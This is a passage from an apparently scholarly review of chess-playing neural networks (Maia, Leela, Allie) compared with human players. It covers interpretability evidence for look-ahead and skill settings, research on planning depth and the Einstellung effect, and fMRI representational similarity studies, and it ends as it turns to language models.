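The choice of training positions gives the retrained step a shortcut. This weakens the case that Maia-2 has the knowledge at low settings and fails to use it, for which the rise to 82.8 percent looks like the best evidence. A position qualified for a concept only if the concept was present, the best move dealt with it and the weak setting's move didn't. For the concept "my piece on e4 has more attackers than defenders", the best move in every training position therefore responds to the threat, usually by moving the e4 piece or defending it.

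Suppose that at a low setting a blunder elsewhere on the board scores 1.5, the correct retreat from e4 scores 1.0, and the piece's other moves score 0 or less. If retraining adds 1 to the score of every move from e4, the retreat scores highest, at 2.0. The last step can do this through b alone, without using any information about whether the piece is threatened. It will then have learned to favor moving the piece on e4, which will work on the test positions because they passed the same filter.

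Jiao and colleagues checked whether retraining had simply made the network stronger overall. They tested each retrained step on positions for other concepts, where it did worse on average than the unchanged network at all but the lowest settings. They take this as evidence that each step draws on knowledge of its own concept. But a step that had only learned to move the piece on e4 would also do worse in positions where another piece needs attention. A more informative test would use positions where the piece on e4 is safe. If the retrained step left the piece alone there, the step would have to be responding to the threat.

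A habit can't explain the whole improvement, because the last step still has to choose the right square for the piece or the right way to defend it. In the example, the retreat gets the top score only because the low-skill activations already scored it above the piece's other moves. The result therefore shows that these activations contain most of what is needed to find the best move, but not how Maia-2 itself improves at higher settings. Jiao and colleagues point out that its original last step is the same at every setting and receives no rating, so the change must begin earlier.

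Amplifying features had a smaller effect but is in one respect better evidence. Multiplying an inactive feature's activity does nothing, so the improvement depends on something the network has already detected at the low setting. But a feature chosen for threats to the piece on e4 might respond mainly to the presence of a piece there, and amplifying it might simply favour moving that piece. Randomly chosen features are a weak control for this because most of them have nothing to do with e4.

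*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines a similar problem in the engine-taught network of Ruoss and colleagues. A probe detected absolute pins much better from the network's activations than from the raw board or an untrained network, and changing the activations along the "pin" direction changed the network's evaluation. However, control experiments, including one with a placebo direction for a broader concept, limited what this change could show about the network's use of pins. The corresponding control for Maia-2 would be to amplify features for a safe piece on the same square.

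### What the list of concepts leaves out

Jiao and colleagues restricted their list to concepts that a program can label from the current board, without looking ahead. The 1936 position shows how much this can miss. White's best move captures the knight on d5, which has two attackers (the bishop on a2 and the knight on c3) and three defenders (the pawn on e6, the bishop on c6 and the knight on f6). By the list's definition, neither this knight nor any other black piece is under threat. Only one of the 128 threat concepts applies, the one for White's pawn on b2, which the black queen attacks and nothing defends.

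The capture on d5 wins because of what happens after each recapture. A network could represent those consequences at a high setting but not at a low one, and all 172 probes could still give the same results at both. This kind of knowledge also separated de Groot's players, many of whom never mentioned the capture. Jiao and colleagues name planning over several moves and long-term judgment as the next things to study.

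The choice of positions also limits the conclusion. Maia-2 solves all of them at its highest skill setting, so it must have the necessary knowledge at that setting. Positions it can't solve at any setting might give a different result, although there would be no high-skill success to compare with.

The selection also excludes positions where a higher setting makes the choice worse. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found positions where weaker players made fewer errors than stronger ones. It also found that a position's difficulty, measured by the share of available moves that are blunders, can predict errors better than the player's skill or remaining time. The positions where stronger players do worse would be particularly useful for testing whether a network resembles people. One possible cause is a familiar pattern that misleads only players who know it.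 If so, an imitation network should make the same mistake more often as its setting rises.

### What weaker players lack and what they overlook

Weaker players recall game positions less well, which shows that they lack something stronger players have. Maia-2 doesn't lack it at a low skill setting, because it receives all the pieces and its first layers process them exactly as they do at a high setting. A network from early in training, such as AlphaZero when McGrath and colleagues could detect few concepts in it, is probably a closer match to a weak player.

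Chess players of every level overlook things they know. One form of this is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) describes an experiment in which experts had to find the quickest checkmate. They found a familiar five-move mate but missed a three-move mate. They said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar mate. When the researchers altered the position to remove the familiar mate, other experts found the three-move one, so the first group probably had the knowledge to find it too.

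In an earlier experiment of this kind, the familiar solution made players perform like people three standard deviations, or roughly 600 rating points, weaker. Sheridan and Reingold compared 17 experts, with an average rating of 2223, and 17 unrated club players. In one problem the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three others it was a blunder, and none of the experts and only a minority of the club players chose it. The two groups chose the familiar move equally often in only one problem, so this is weak evidence that skill offers no protection.

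At its low settings, Maia-2 resembles these players in preferring a worse move even though it has most of the information needed to find the better one. The cause must be different, because the players' eyes stayed on their first idea for much of the time they spent thinking, whereas Maia-2 processes the whole board in a single pass. Its rating input does act on its attention mechanism, but that mechanism mixes maps of the whole board and has no obvious connection to where a person looks. Another difference is that the Einstellung effect occurs in strong players, while Jiao and colleagues selected positions where Maia-2 goes wrong only at lower settings.

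A low setting also represents many players who know different things. Suppose that 30 percent of players rated 1100 find a certain fork and the other 70 percent don't know the pattern. To match them, the network has to give the fork a probability of 30 percent at that setting, so it has to distinguish positions with the fork from positions without it. Predicting these players well therefore requires the network to detect a pattern that most of them don't know, and their ignorance only lowers the probability it gives the right move.

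Results for the Otter network are consistent with weak players differing from one another in the moves they choose. Tarun Kumar S found that for players rated below 1100, the move played was among the network's five most probable moves 86 percent of the time, but the network's first choice matched the move played much less often.

Maia-2 therefore reproduces the difference between weak and strong human players mainly in its moves. Lowering the skill setting makes good moves less likely and typical mistakes more likely, and in some positions the network's move doesn't reflect something that the network represents, as happens with people. There is no sign that it also reproduces a beginner's smaller stock of patterns, at least for concepts that don't require looking ahead.

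Separate networks are more likely to reproduce that shortage. The nine original Maia networks would be a good test because they share one design but were trained on games by players of different strengths. Researchers could retrain only the last step of the 1100 and 1900 networks to pick the best move in the same positions. The crowd argument applies to the 1100 network too, but only for moves that some players at that level find. Training would have done little to teach it the patterns behind moves that almost none of them find. If retraining recovered those moves from the 1900 network but not from the 1100 network, the weaker network would lack knowledge much as a beginner does.

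## Recognising patterns and looking ahead

Finding the capture on d5 in the 1936 position takes both recognition and calculation. A player can notice the weak point and then work through the recaptures one at a time. Maia-3 computes its move in a single pass through eight layers, so any information about later moves must be in the same activations as information about the current board.

People can't work through every sequence of moves either. With 30 options at each step, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences of four half-moves (moves by one side). *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposed solution, plan-until-habit, in which a person searches a few steps ahead, then judges the position reached by values learned from experience. Brain recordings suggest that conscious step-by-step simulation takes about 800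 milliseconds per step. On the plan-until-habit account, recognition suggests which moves to consider and also provides the evaluation at the end of each line.

### How far ahead strong players look

De Groot counted the moves that players mentioned while thinking aloud. Grandmasters and weaker players differed mainly in which moves they examined, and little in how many they considered or how deeply they searched. Even grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 continuations. The sample was small, though, and spoken reports are incomplete, so de Groot could have missed a moderate difference in search.

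*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster's rated strength was only slightly lower when playing about six grandmasters at once than in tournament games. Simultaneous play leaves little time to calculate, which suggests that recognition accounts for much of the grandmaster's strength, although a player who calculates very fast would also play almost as well under these conditions.

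Researchers can't reliably estimate how far ahead chess players look from their moves alone, because the game is too complex. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, therefore used a simpler game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers' model of a player scores each position using a weighted count of certain features, plus some random noise. It then repeatedly extends the line that currently looks best for both sides and drops moves that score badly. It also leaves out some features at random to imitate lapses of attention.

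The team fitted the model to each person's moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the model's search tree, counting both players' moves. In games between people, the fitted model predicted 40.8 percent of the moves that were not used to fit it.

In the main experiment, 30 people played over five sessions and gained an average of 90 Elo points. Estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer overlooked features, and a loss of about seven to slightly worse feature weights. These parts don't add up exactly to 90. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth rose by almost a full step over their first 100 games.

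These depths are estimates from a model. They range from four to six steps, which is more than players report, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower depths but still shows the increase with expertise. When players had more time per move, their estimated depth rose but their results didn't improve, apparently because they overlooked more features.

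The two results are easier to reconcile than they look because de Groot compared experienced chess players with some of the best in the world, while van Opheusden and colleagues followed people through their first hours of a new game. Search depth could increase quickly at first and then more slowly as players improve. Even in chess, studies disagree about whether stronger players search more. Van Opheusden and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Campitelli and Gobet in which, according to its title, skilled players "search more and deeper". In a later think-aloud experiment, masters searched faster than weaker players.

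Better recognition may make deeper search possible. In a memory test by van Opheusden and colleagues, stronger players were better at rebuilding the features that the model uses to judge positions. If players recognise those features faster, they can judge more positions in the same time. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* similarly proposes that templates let chess players store imagined positions quickly, search among types of position as well as moves, and fill in details that fade from the mental picture.

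In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) call the four-in-a-row game relatively simple. Chess has many more patterns to learn, so recognition probably accounts for a larger share of skill there. The four-in-a-row study is still good evidence that planning can deepen with practice, but we can learn little about chess from its division of the 90 points.

### Future moves in a single pass

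In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer version of Leela's network with its search switched off. It still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller, weaker one didn't.

In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight never goes to h4, but if Leela looks ahead, the activations for h4 should still affect the score of the knight move.

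Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched in activations from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell:

log odds = ln(p/(1 − p)).

At layer 10, patching the square where White's follow-up lands lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, which would cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered them by an average of only 0.55. In the example, the changed square mattered most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the final ones.

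One attention head, L12H12, appears to carry information from h4 back to g6. When the researchers set the attention weight linking the two landing squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, but this is a large drop for one of the about 1.5 million such weights that Leela computes for each position.

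Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that would make the follow-up move and stopped them from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles. Leela apparently uses these heads to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

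A probe could also read where the follow-up would land. It compares the activations h for the first move's landing square t with those for each candidate square y:

P(y) = softmax(h(y)ᵀUᵀVh(t) + c),

where training chooses the matrices U and V and the number c. The probe found the right square 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on a network with random weights. This doesn't mean that Leela represents its next two moves in 92 percent of ordinary positions. The puzzles each have one clear solution, and the researchers kept only those that Leela solved.

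*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to White's third and fourth moves and found weaker traces of both. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disturbing the follow-up to one of them often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it compares the two lines.

This look-ahead probably comes from Leela's training. Jenner and colleagues explain that the network was trained to reproduce the results of an earlier model's searches, which strongly favoured doing some of that work internally. Human moves also reflect calculation, at least in slower games between strong players, so a network trained to imitate them might also learn to look ahead. Nobody appears to have run these tests on Maia-3.

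### Calculation or multi-move patterns

The main published objection is that Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when Black's king is on h8, g8 is covered, and a rook can reach the h-file. The rook's landing square would then affect the network's choice of move, and a probe could find that square, even if the network did not work through the moves. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument and tests it on chess problems by human composers, which look unlike ordinary games.

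The test used 1,895 problems, each with only one winning first move, and Leela chose that move slightly more than half the time. It solved problems with long mates more often than those with short ones, although long mates should have been harder if it had found the moves by calculating to the end. Such calculation should also have produced a high estimated chance of winning when Leela chose the right move, but the estimate was about 40 percent when it was right and 30 percent when it was wrong. When White was far behind in material, the estimate dropped to nearly zero even in problems that Leela solved.

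Jenner replied that the problems may be so hard that Leela often gets the first move right only because it looks natural. To guard against this, the original experiment had left out puzzles that the weaker network could solve. But Jenner also thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the post's author concedes that the results fit a mixture of pattern recognition and look-ahead. Cruz likewise says the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

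The composed problems are good evidence that Leela doesn't usually verify a win the way a person would, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that information about later moves affects which move it chooses in some positions.

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a logit lens to read the preferred move after each layer of the same Leela network. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the preferred move was the solution at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Patching and ablation gave similar patterns to those in the puzzles Leela solved, and a probe could still predict the follow-up move with up to 79 percent accuracy.

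The later layers tended to favour safer moves. Leela's final choice was a quiet move in 68.3 percent of these puzzles, although most of the solutions were checks and captures. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles. The adjustment also made Leela fail some puzzles it had previously solved, so the preference for safety is useful in other puzzles.

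This is probably the clearest difference from how people divide the work between recognising patterns and looking ahead. A player who has calculated a forced checkmate will normally play it, however risky the first move looks, because players use calculation to check their first impressions. In Leela, information about the mate is one influence on a move's score, and a general bias towards safe moves can outweigh it.

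### Deeper layers and deeper planning

Litman asked whether a higher skill setting changes where in Maia-3 the choice of a move takes shape. The measure is called the causal center of mass:

C = Σ ℓm(ℓ) / Σ m(ℓ).

Here ℓ is the layer's number, counting from zero. To calculate m(ℓ), the researcher removes each of the layer's heads in turn and adds up the absolute changes in the move's score. Suppose m(2) is 3, m(6) is 1, and the other layers contribute nothing. The center is then (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3. If m(6) rises to 3, the center moves to 4, even though m(2) hasn't changed.

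Litman raised the rating setting from 700 to 2500 in the version of Maia-3 with 23 million weights and measured forks of the king and queen. The main analysis used only positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every setting. The center moved deeper by 0.52 layers for forks by pawns and rooks, 0.55 for bishops and 0.88 for knights. Roughly half or more of each shift occurred between 700 and 1100.

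In the same positions, the center also moved deeper for the best alternative to the fork, by 0.22 to 0.29 layers depending on the piece, and for blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Quiet moves shifted too. The alternatives and blunders became less likely as the setting rose, so growing confidence in a move can't explain the effect. A logit lens, which doesn't involve removing heads, gave a similar result. Forks reached 75 percent of their final score later at higher settings.

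Litman points out that the direction of the shift matches the finding by van Opheusden and colleagues that planning deepens with expertise. But planning depth is the number of moves considered ahead, while a layer is a step of arithmetic that may have nothing to do with future moves. The psychologist Tom Griffiths had suggested to Litman that skill should produce the opposite shift, because a more skilled network might detect forks earlier and have more layers left to use them.

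Litman's results for puzzles weaken the analogy further. The table shows how much further the solution's center moved than the center of the best alternative move in the same position.

| Type of solution | Extra shift, in layers |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.51 |
| Smothered mate, a checkmate by a knight | 0.30 |
| Capturing an undefended piece | 0.24 |
| Checkmate in one | 0.15 |
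| Checkmate in three | 0.12 |
| Checkmate in two | 0.10 |
| Long solution without checkmate | 0.10 |
| Sacrifice | 0.01 |

The shifts for checkmate in three and checkmate in one are about the same, with overlapping margins of error, even though the first takes five half-moves and the second takes one. Capturing an undefended piece needs hardly any look-ahead but has a larger shift than either. Sacrifices, which usually bring a benefit only after further moves, show no clear extra shift.

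The piece and tactic involved therefore seem to matter more than the length of the solution. Litman attributes the shift to specialised heads in later layers. For knight forks, the contributions of two such heads grew four- to eightfold, until together they made up 30 percent of the total.

Repeating the patching experiment of Jenner and colleagues on Maia-3 at low and high settings would test the analogy better. Maia-3 also keeps separate activations for each square, so the method should work there too. If strong settings involve deeper planning, disturbing the activations for the square where a follow-up move lands should reduce the first move's score more at 2500 than at 700.

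### What explicit search adds

Allie's designers combined the network with a search that tries out lines of play and scores them with Allie's predictions of who will win. The search runs an average of 50 simulations per move, with the number proportional to the time a person would probably spend on that move. Zhang and colleagues found that this version predicted human moves better than the network alone for players rated 2300 and above, although the improvement across all players was only 0.2 percentage points.

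Search made a much larger difference to playing strength. Against opponents rated about 2500, the network alone performed at 2136 and the version with search at 2528. Some of the difference may arise because the network alone picked its moves at random according to their predicted probabilities. When it always played its most probable move at a setting of 2500, it performed at 2260. A version that ran 50 simulations for every move performed at 2318, yet it predicted human moves about as well as the version that varied its search.

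The improvement at high ratings suggests that Allie's single pass misses something that strong players find by calculating. But search made the original Maia networks' predictions worse, perhaps because those networks imitated players rated only 1100 to 1900, who calculate less reliably.

But Allie's limits may not apply to all single-pass networks. Leela plays at a high level without search, and the largest Maia-3 predicts human moves better overall than Allie does with search. Adding the same kind of search to Maia-3 would help test this. If its predictions for players above 2300 barely improved, a better network could probably capture in one pass most of what search adds for Allie.

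## Similarity between positions in brains and networks

A player who calculates works through one line at a time, while Maia-3 scores every move in a single pass, so researchers can't match their internal states step by step. They can still compare which positions each one treats as alike, without first naming any concepts or features. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes similar comparisons in other fields, including work by neuroscientists who have looked for a common code in the brains of people and monkeys.

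### Three boards and three distances

The usual method is representational similarity analysis. Take three boards. White can force checkmate on board A. Board B is the same except for one pawn, which prevents the mate. Board C looks quite different, but White can force checkmate there too. A toy network layer has two activations, which are (0, 0) for A, (0, 4) for B and (3, 0) for C. The distance between boards x and y is

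d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)²).

The researcher then writes down what the distances would be if only one property mattered, with 0 for two boards that share it and 1 for two that don't.

| Pair | Distance in the layer | Appearance rule | Checkmate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with the layer's distances | | 0 | 0.87 |

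This layer groups the boards by checkmate, not by appearance.

A brain scan might record activity at a thousand points in some region. Nobody knows which of those points, if any, corresponds to the layer's first activation, but the recordings also yield three distances. Distances of 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0 would correlate perfectly with the layer's. Distances of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 would follow the appearance rule exactly and have no correlation with the layer's. Three pairs are far too few for a real comparison, but 40 boards give 40 × 39/2 = 780 pairs.

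Two systems can have the same distances between positions and still represent them with different units, because rotating a layer's activations mixes them together without changing any distance. Comparing distances can therefore show that a network and a player group positions similarly, but not whether they group pieces in the same way.

### Counting dimensions

The participation ratio measures how many dimensions a system's activity effectively uses:

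PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²).

Each λ is the variance of activity across boards along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 effective dimensions. Three equal variances would give 3, and variation in a single direction would give 1.

With few boards, the ratio comes out too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive the approximation

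1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true),

where P is the number of boards and Q the number of recorded points. With 40 boards and a very large number of points, a true value of 40 would come out as 20, and a true value of 10 as 8. Two groups that see the same boards can still be compared, although the difference between them will look smaller than it is.

Noise raises the ratio. If it adds 1 to the variance in each of ten directions, the variances 4, 1 and 1 become 5, 2, 2 and seven 1s, and the ratio rises from 2 to 6.4. A group with noisier recordings will therefore seem to use more dimensions, even if the underlying signal is the same.

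### Checkmates in the scanner

Costantino, Bilalić and Op de Beeck (2025), in *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, applied both measures to functional MRI, which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 20 experts rated at least 1800 and 20 unrated novices who knew the rules and could recognise a checkmate. Everyone saw the same 40 boards, 20 with a checkmate for White and 20 near-copies in which a single pawn prevented it. The boards also differed in what the researchers call strategy, meaning the pieces involved and the complexity of the mate. For example, one set of boards had mates by queen and rook, and another by knight and bishop.

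According to *Science of Chess*, a Lichess blog series that describes the study, each board stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds. Players pressed a button if the board was better for White than the previous one.

Brain activity in experts and novices matched the appearance rule about equally well, mostly in visual areas at the back of the brain. But only 20 of the 780 pairs count as alike under that rule, so the similar scores don't show that the two groups encode appearance in the same way in every respect. The experts' activity matched the checkmate and strategy rules more closely than the novices' did. These differences appeared in parietal areas that earlier work links to rapid retrieval from memory, in intermediate visual areas, and in premotor and prefrontal areas. Appearance can hardly explain the checkmate result, because each checkmate board looked most like a board without a checkmate.

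The button presses are a bigger worry, because the decision or the press itself may produce some of the activity that distinguishes boards with a mate, particularly in premotor areas. The experts' preferences closely followed whether a board contained a mate, while the novices' showed little order, so the experts must have pressed the button more often for boards with a mate. This objection applies less to the strategy result, because the experts' brain activity grouped boards by strategy but their preferences showed no visible grouping of this kind. Some of the grouping in brain activity may come from seeing which pieces were on the board, although the novices saw the same pieces and their activity followed the grouping by strategy less closely.

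The experts also had lower participation ratios in most regions. The abstract of a longer version, Costantino, Platonov and colleagues' *Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain* (2025), describes a shift in the brain's representations "from surface visual features to high-level, relational information". "Shift" seems too strong, because the experts' activity followed the appearance rule as closely as the novices' did. The experts appear to have gained relational information without losing visual information.

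### How far the scans support chunking

Costantino and colleagues say that their results fit chunk and template theories, which they think predict more compact representations in experts. But the study doesn't test for chunks, because a chunk groups pieces within one position, while the participation ratio describes how activity differs between positions. A player who saw five familiar chunks on every board, but different ones each time, could produce activity with many dimensions, and someone who noticed only whether White had a mate could produce activity with one dimension.

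The ratio can also fall without any compression. If a novice's activity has variances of 2, 2 and 2, the ratio is 3. An expert who responds more strongly to the difference between boards with and without a mate might have variances of 8, 2 and 2. The ratio is then 144/72 = 2, although the expert still encodes everything the novice does. The lower ratios may therefore partly reflect the checkmate result. Researchers could test this by subtracting the average difference between the two kinds of board and recalculating the ratios.

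Noise could also contribute, because novices who were guessing may have responded less consistently to the same board. Participants also completed five to ten scanning runs each, so some averages were noisier than others. The equal scores on the appearance rule suggest that the novices' recordings were not much worse overall, but that rule mainly tests visual areas. Chun and colleagues offer a noise correction that needs two separate recordings of the same boards, which the repeated runs should provide.

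It is also unclear whether learning usually makes brain activity lower-dimensional. Outside chess, *Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations* (Evelyn Tang and colleagues, 2017) links successful learning to higher-dimensional activity.

*Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess* comes closer to the memory research behind chunking theory because it used random boards. These boards produced more activity than normal ones in several of the experts' brain areas, including parietal and frontal regions that earlier research had linked to deliberate grouping of items. In less skilled players, they produced extra activity only in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area. We would expect this pattern if experts recognise chunks on normal boards with little effort but have to search for them on random ones. It could also occur if experts were surprised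 by the random boards or tried harder to make sense of them. The amount of activity in a region is not enough to determine what the region encodes.

Representational similarity analysis could test for chunks more directly. Some pairs of boards would share a familiar formation, such as a castled king behind three pawns, and differ everywhere else. Other pairs would have the same number of pieces in common, but on scattered squares. Chunking theory predicts that experts' brain activity would be more similar for pairs that share a formation than for pairs that share scattered pieces, and that this difference would be smaller in novices. Researchers could run the same boards through a network.

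### Players' errors and two networks' errors

The same group had compared players with networks in an earlier study, *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players* (Costantino, Gunay and colleagues, 2024). They joined two networks. The first turned a picture of a board into a description of the pieces, and the second was a public version of AlphaZero that had learned from labelled examples instead of self-play.

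Across 5,000 boards, distances between the network's representations mostly reflected low-level visual details in the early layers and increasingly reflected Stockfish's evaluations in later ones. Brain scans of 20 experts and 13 novices showed a similar order, with visual properties represented mainly at the back of the brain and strategic ones further forward. Costantino and colleagues see a parallel between the network and the brain.

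The parallel between the network and the brain is loose, because the study didn't correlate the network's distances between positions with the brain's. The network results and the scans also used different sets of boards and different properties. Part of the network's progression from visual details to chess was built in, since its first stage only had to read pictures. Any system that starts with an image and ends with an evaluation will probably progress this way, as probes of other networks also suggest. Two such systems could still differ completely in which positions they represent as similar.

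The comparison of errors was more direct. People answered questions about the 40 boards online, and the researchers gave the same boards to the supervised network and to Leela. They measured similarity as 1 minus the distance between two patterns of errors. The experts' errors were more like Leela's, and the non-experts' were more like the supervised network's. Costantino and colleagues suggest that a network may need long training without human labels to behave like a skilled player.

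However, the two networks also differ greatly in accuracy. On the 5,000 boards, Leela was almost always right, while the supervised network was right 58 percent of the time. The table shows how this could affect the comparison, assuming that Leela gets all 40 boards right, the supervised network gets 23 right, and no one's mistakes are related to anyone else's.

| Imaginary player | Boards right | Boards where the player and Leela differ | Boards where the player and the supervised network differ |
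|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 36 | 4 | about 18 |
| Novice | 16 | 24 | about 21 |

The expert is closer to Leela and the novice is closer to the supervised network, even though their mistakes are unrelated. When a network makes no mistakes, a player's similarity to it is just the player's accuracy. On these assumptions, a player who gets more than half the boards right would be closer to Leela, so the result for novices depends on their accuracy. Costantino and colleagues don't report the non-experts' accuracy. If it was above half, those players may have shared some specific mistakes with the supervised network.

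*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency to deal with this problem:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp)/(1 − p_exp).

Here p_obs is the share of boards on which two systems are both right or both wrong, and p_exp is the share we would expect from their accuracies alone. For the imaginary expert and the supervised network, p_obs and p_exp are both 0.56, so κ is 0. If two systems are equally accurate and one copies 30 percent of the other's answers, κ is 0.3.

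Applying this formula to the existing data wouldn't make the comparison with Leela useful. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove that κ is always 0 when exactly one of the two systems makes no mistakes, so κ measures almost nothing when the network is nearly perfect. They recommend choosing items that people get right about half the time. They also find that even with 400 items, the margin of error spans about 0.2 units of κ. With 40 boards, it would be roughly three times as wide.

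The 2024 paper also doesn't specify whether the supervised network learned from human moves, an engine's moves or something else, so we can't treat that network as an imitation network like Maia. Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim of a match between expert players and networks in an abstract with the same title, but give no figures.

### Mario instead of chess

No published study appears to have compared an imitation network's distances between chess positions with players' similarity judgments or brain activity. In the nearest equivalent, *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame* (2026), Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues scanned five people for about 15 hours each while they played Super Mario Bros. The researchers then trained small networks of the same design on the game, one by reinforcement learning with rewards for progress, and others to predict which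 buttons a particular player pressed. They tested how well a weighted sum of each network's activations could predict the player's brain activity.

Networks trained by reinforcement learning predicted brain activity slightly better than networks trained by imitation. Both did better than a network trained on a visual task and an untrained network with random weights, but the differences were less than one percentage point of the variation in brain activity. On game levels that the researchers had kept out of training, every network's predictions were much worse, and the untrained network did better on average than the imitation networks.

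The game has few kinds of images, which may explain why random weights did so well. Chess boards have only twelve kinds of piece, so a chess study could easily have the same problem and needs an untrained network as a control. The result is also a reason not to assume that imitating people's actions makes a network more like their brains.

Paugam and colleagues also describe an experiment with a different game, in which networks trained on one person's play predicted that person's brain activity better than networks trained on someone else's. This is better evidence that imitation can capture something about the person. A similar experiment in chess could test whether a Maia network trained on club players' games predicts club players' brain activity better than one trained on masters' games.

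Research on images gives another reason to try. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that training data and objective had a large effect on how well networks matched people's similarity judgments, while network size and design had almost none.

### What a chess study would need

As with probes, researchers would need an imitation network and a self-play network that differ only in their training. They could use the design of Monroe and colleagues or the older one that Maia shares with Leela, as *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) notes. None of the original Maia networks imitates masters, so a comparison with masters would need a new network trained on masters' games.

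The choice of boards matters even more, because the study needs boards on which strong players disagree with engines. If the set contained only checkmates and near-copies of them, a good player, a self-play network and an imitation network should all separate the mates from the other positions. The distances between positions would then be similar for all three, whatever else they represent. A more useful pair would be two positions in which White has a natural-looking sacrifice near Black's king. Strong players usually expect the sacrifice to work in both, but an engine finds a defence in one of them. If players judge the positions to be alike, an imitation network should place them close together and a self-play network should place them further apart.

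*Chess position representations in AI and humans*, a set of undated slides, tests whether a neural engine's activations can predict which puzzles are harder than average for people. The predictions were right only 55 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The slides are a weak source, but they suggest that an engine's activations reveal little about what people find hard.

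Players could look at three boards at a time and pick the odd one out. Forty boards make 9,880 sets of three, which researchers could divide among many players online. These judgments would be easier to collect than brain scans and less likely to reflect a button press. If the judgments showed a difference, researchers could then run scans. Hoplab's *fMRI workflow example* says that the full code for the chess scans is public, so researchers wouldn't have to build the analysis from scratch. Hoplab also recorded where people looked, which would help show whether two boards produced similar brain activity only because players looked at the same squares.

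Since the two networks would agree about most pairs of boards, a simple correlation with the players' judgments wouldn't be enough. Researchers would need the correlation that remains after removing what the imitation network shares with the self-play network:

r(H,M | S) = (r(H,M) − r(H,S)·r(M,S)) / √((1 − r(H,S)²)(1 − r(M,S)²)).

If the human judgments correlate at 0.30 with the imitation network and 0.28 with the self-play network, and the two networks correlate with each other at 0.90, then controlling for the self-play network reduces the correlation between the human judgments and the imitation network to about 0.11. Most of the 0.30 would then come from features that self-play also produces.

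Picking whichever of a network's many layers fits best would inflate the result, so researchers should choose the layer using one half of the boards and test it on the other. They should use the players' agreement with one another as the ceiling for a network's fit. If the imitation network still fit clearly better across several training runs, the likely reason would be its training on human games.

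## What follows for models trained on human data

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text someone wrote, much as Maia learns by predicting the next move someone played. Many people therefore expect human concepts to be easy to find inside such models, and they expect a model that imitates a weaker person to contain only that person's knowledge. They also assume that a feature that fits a human concept does the same job as that concept does in human thought. Some psychologists also hope to learn what people encode by studying imitation models. Chess allows stricter tests of all four ideas than language does, but its exact rules and single task limit how far the results apply to language models.

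### Human concepts with and without human data

People who expect all capable learners to arrive at similar concepts cite AlphaZero, which represents king safety although it was trained without human games. The best-known version of this view for language and image models is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It predicts that models' representations converge as the models improve, whether they are trained on text or images.

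To test this, researchers give pictures to an image model and the captions to a language model. For each item i, they list the k items that each model places nearest to it and measure how much the two lists overlap:

sᵢ = |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k.

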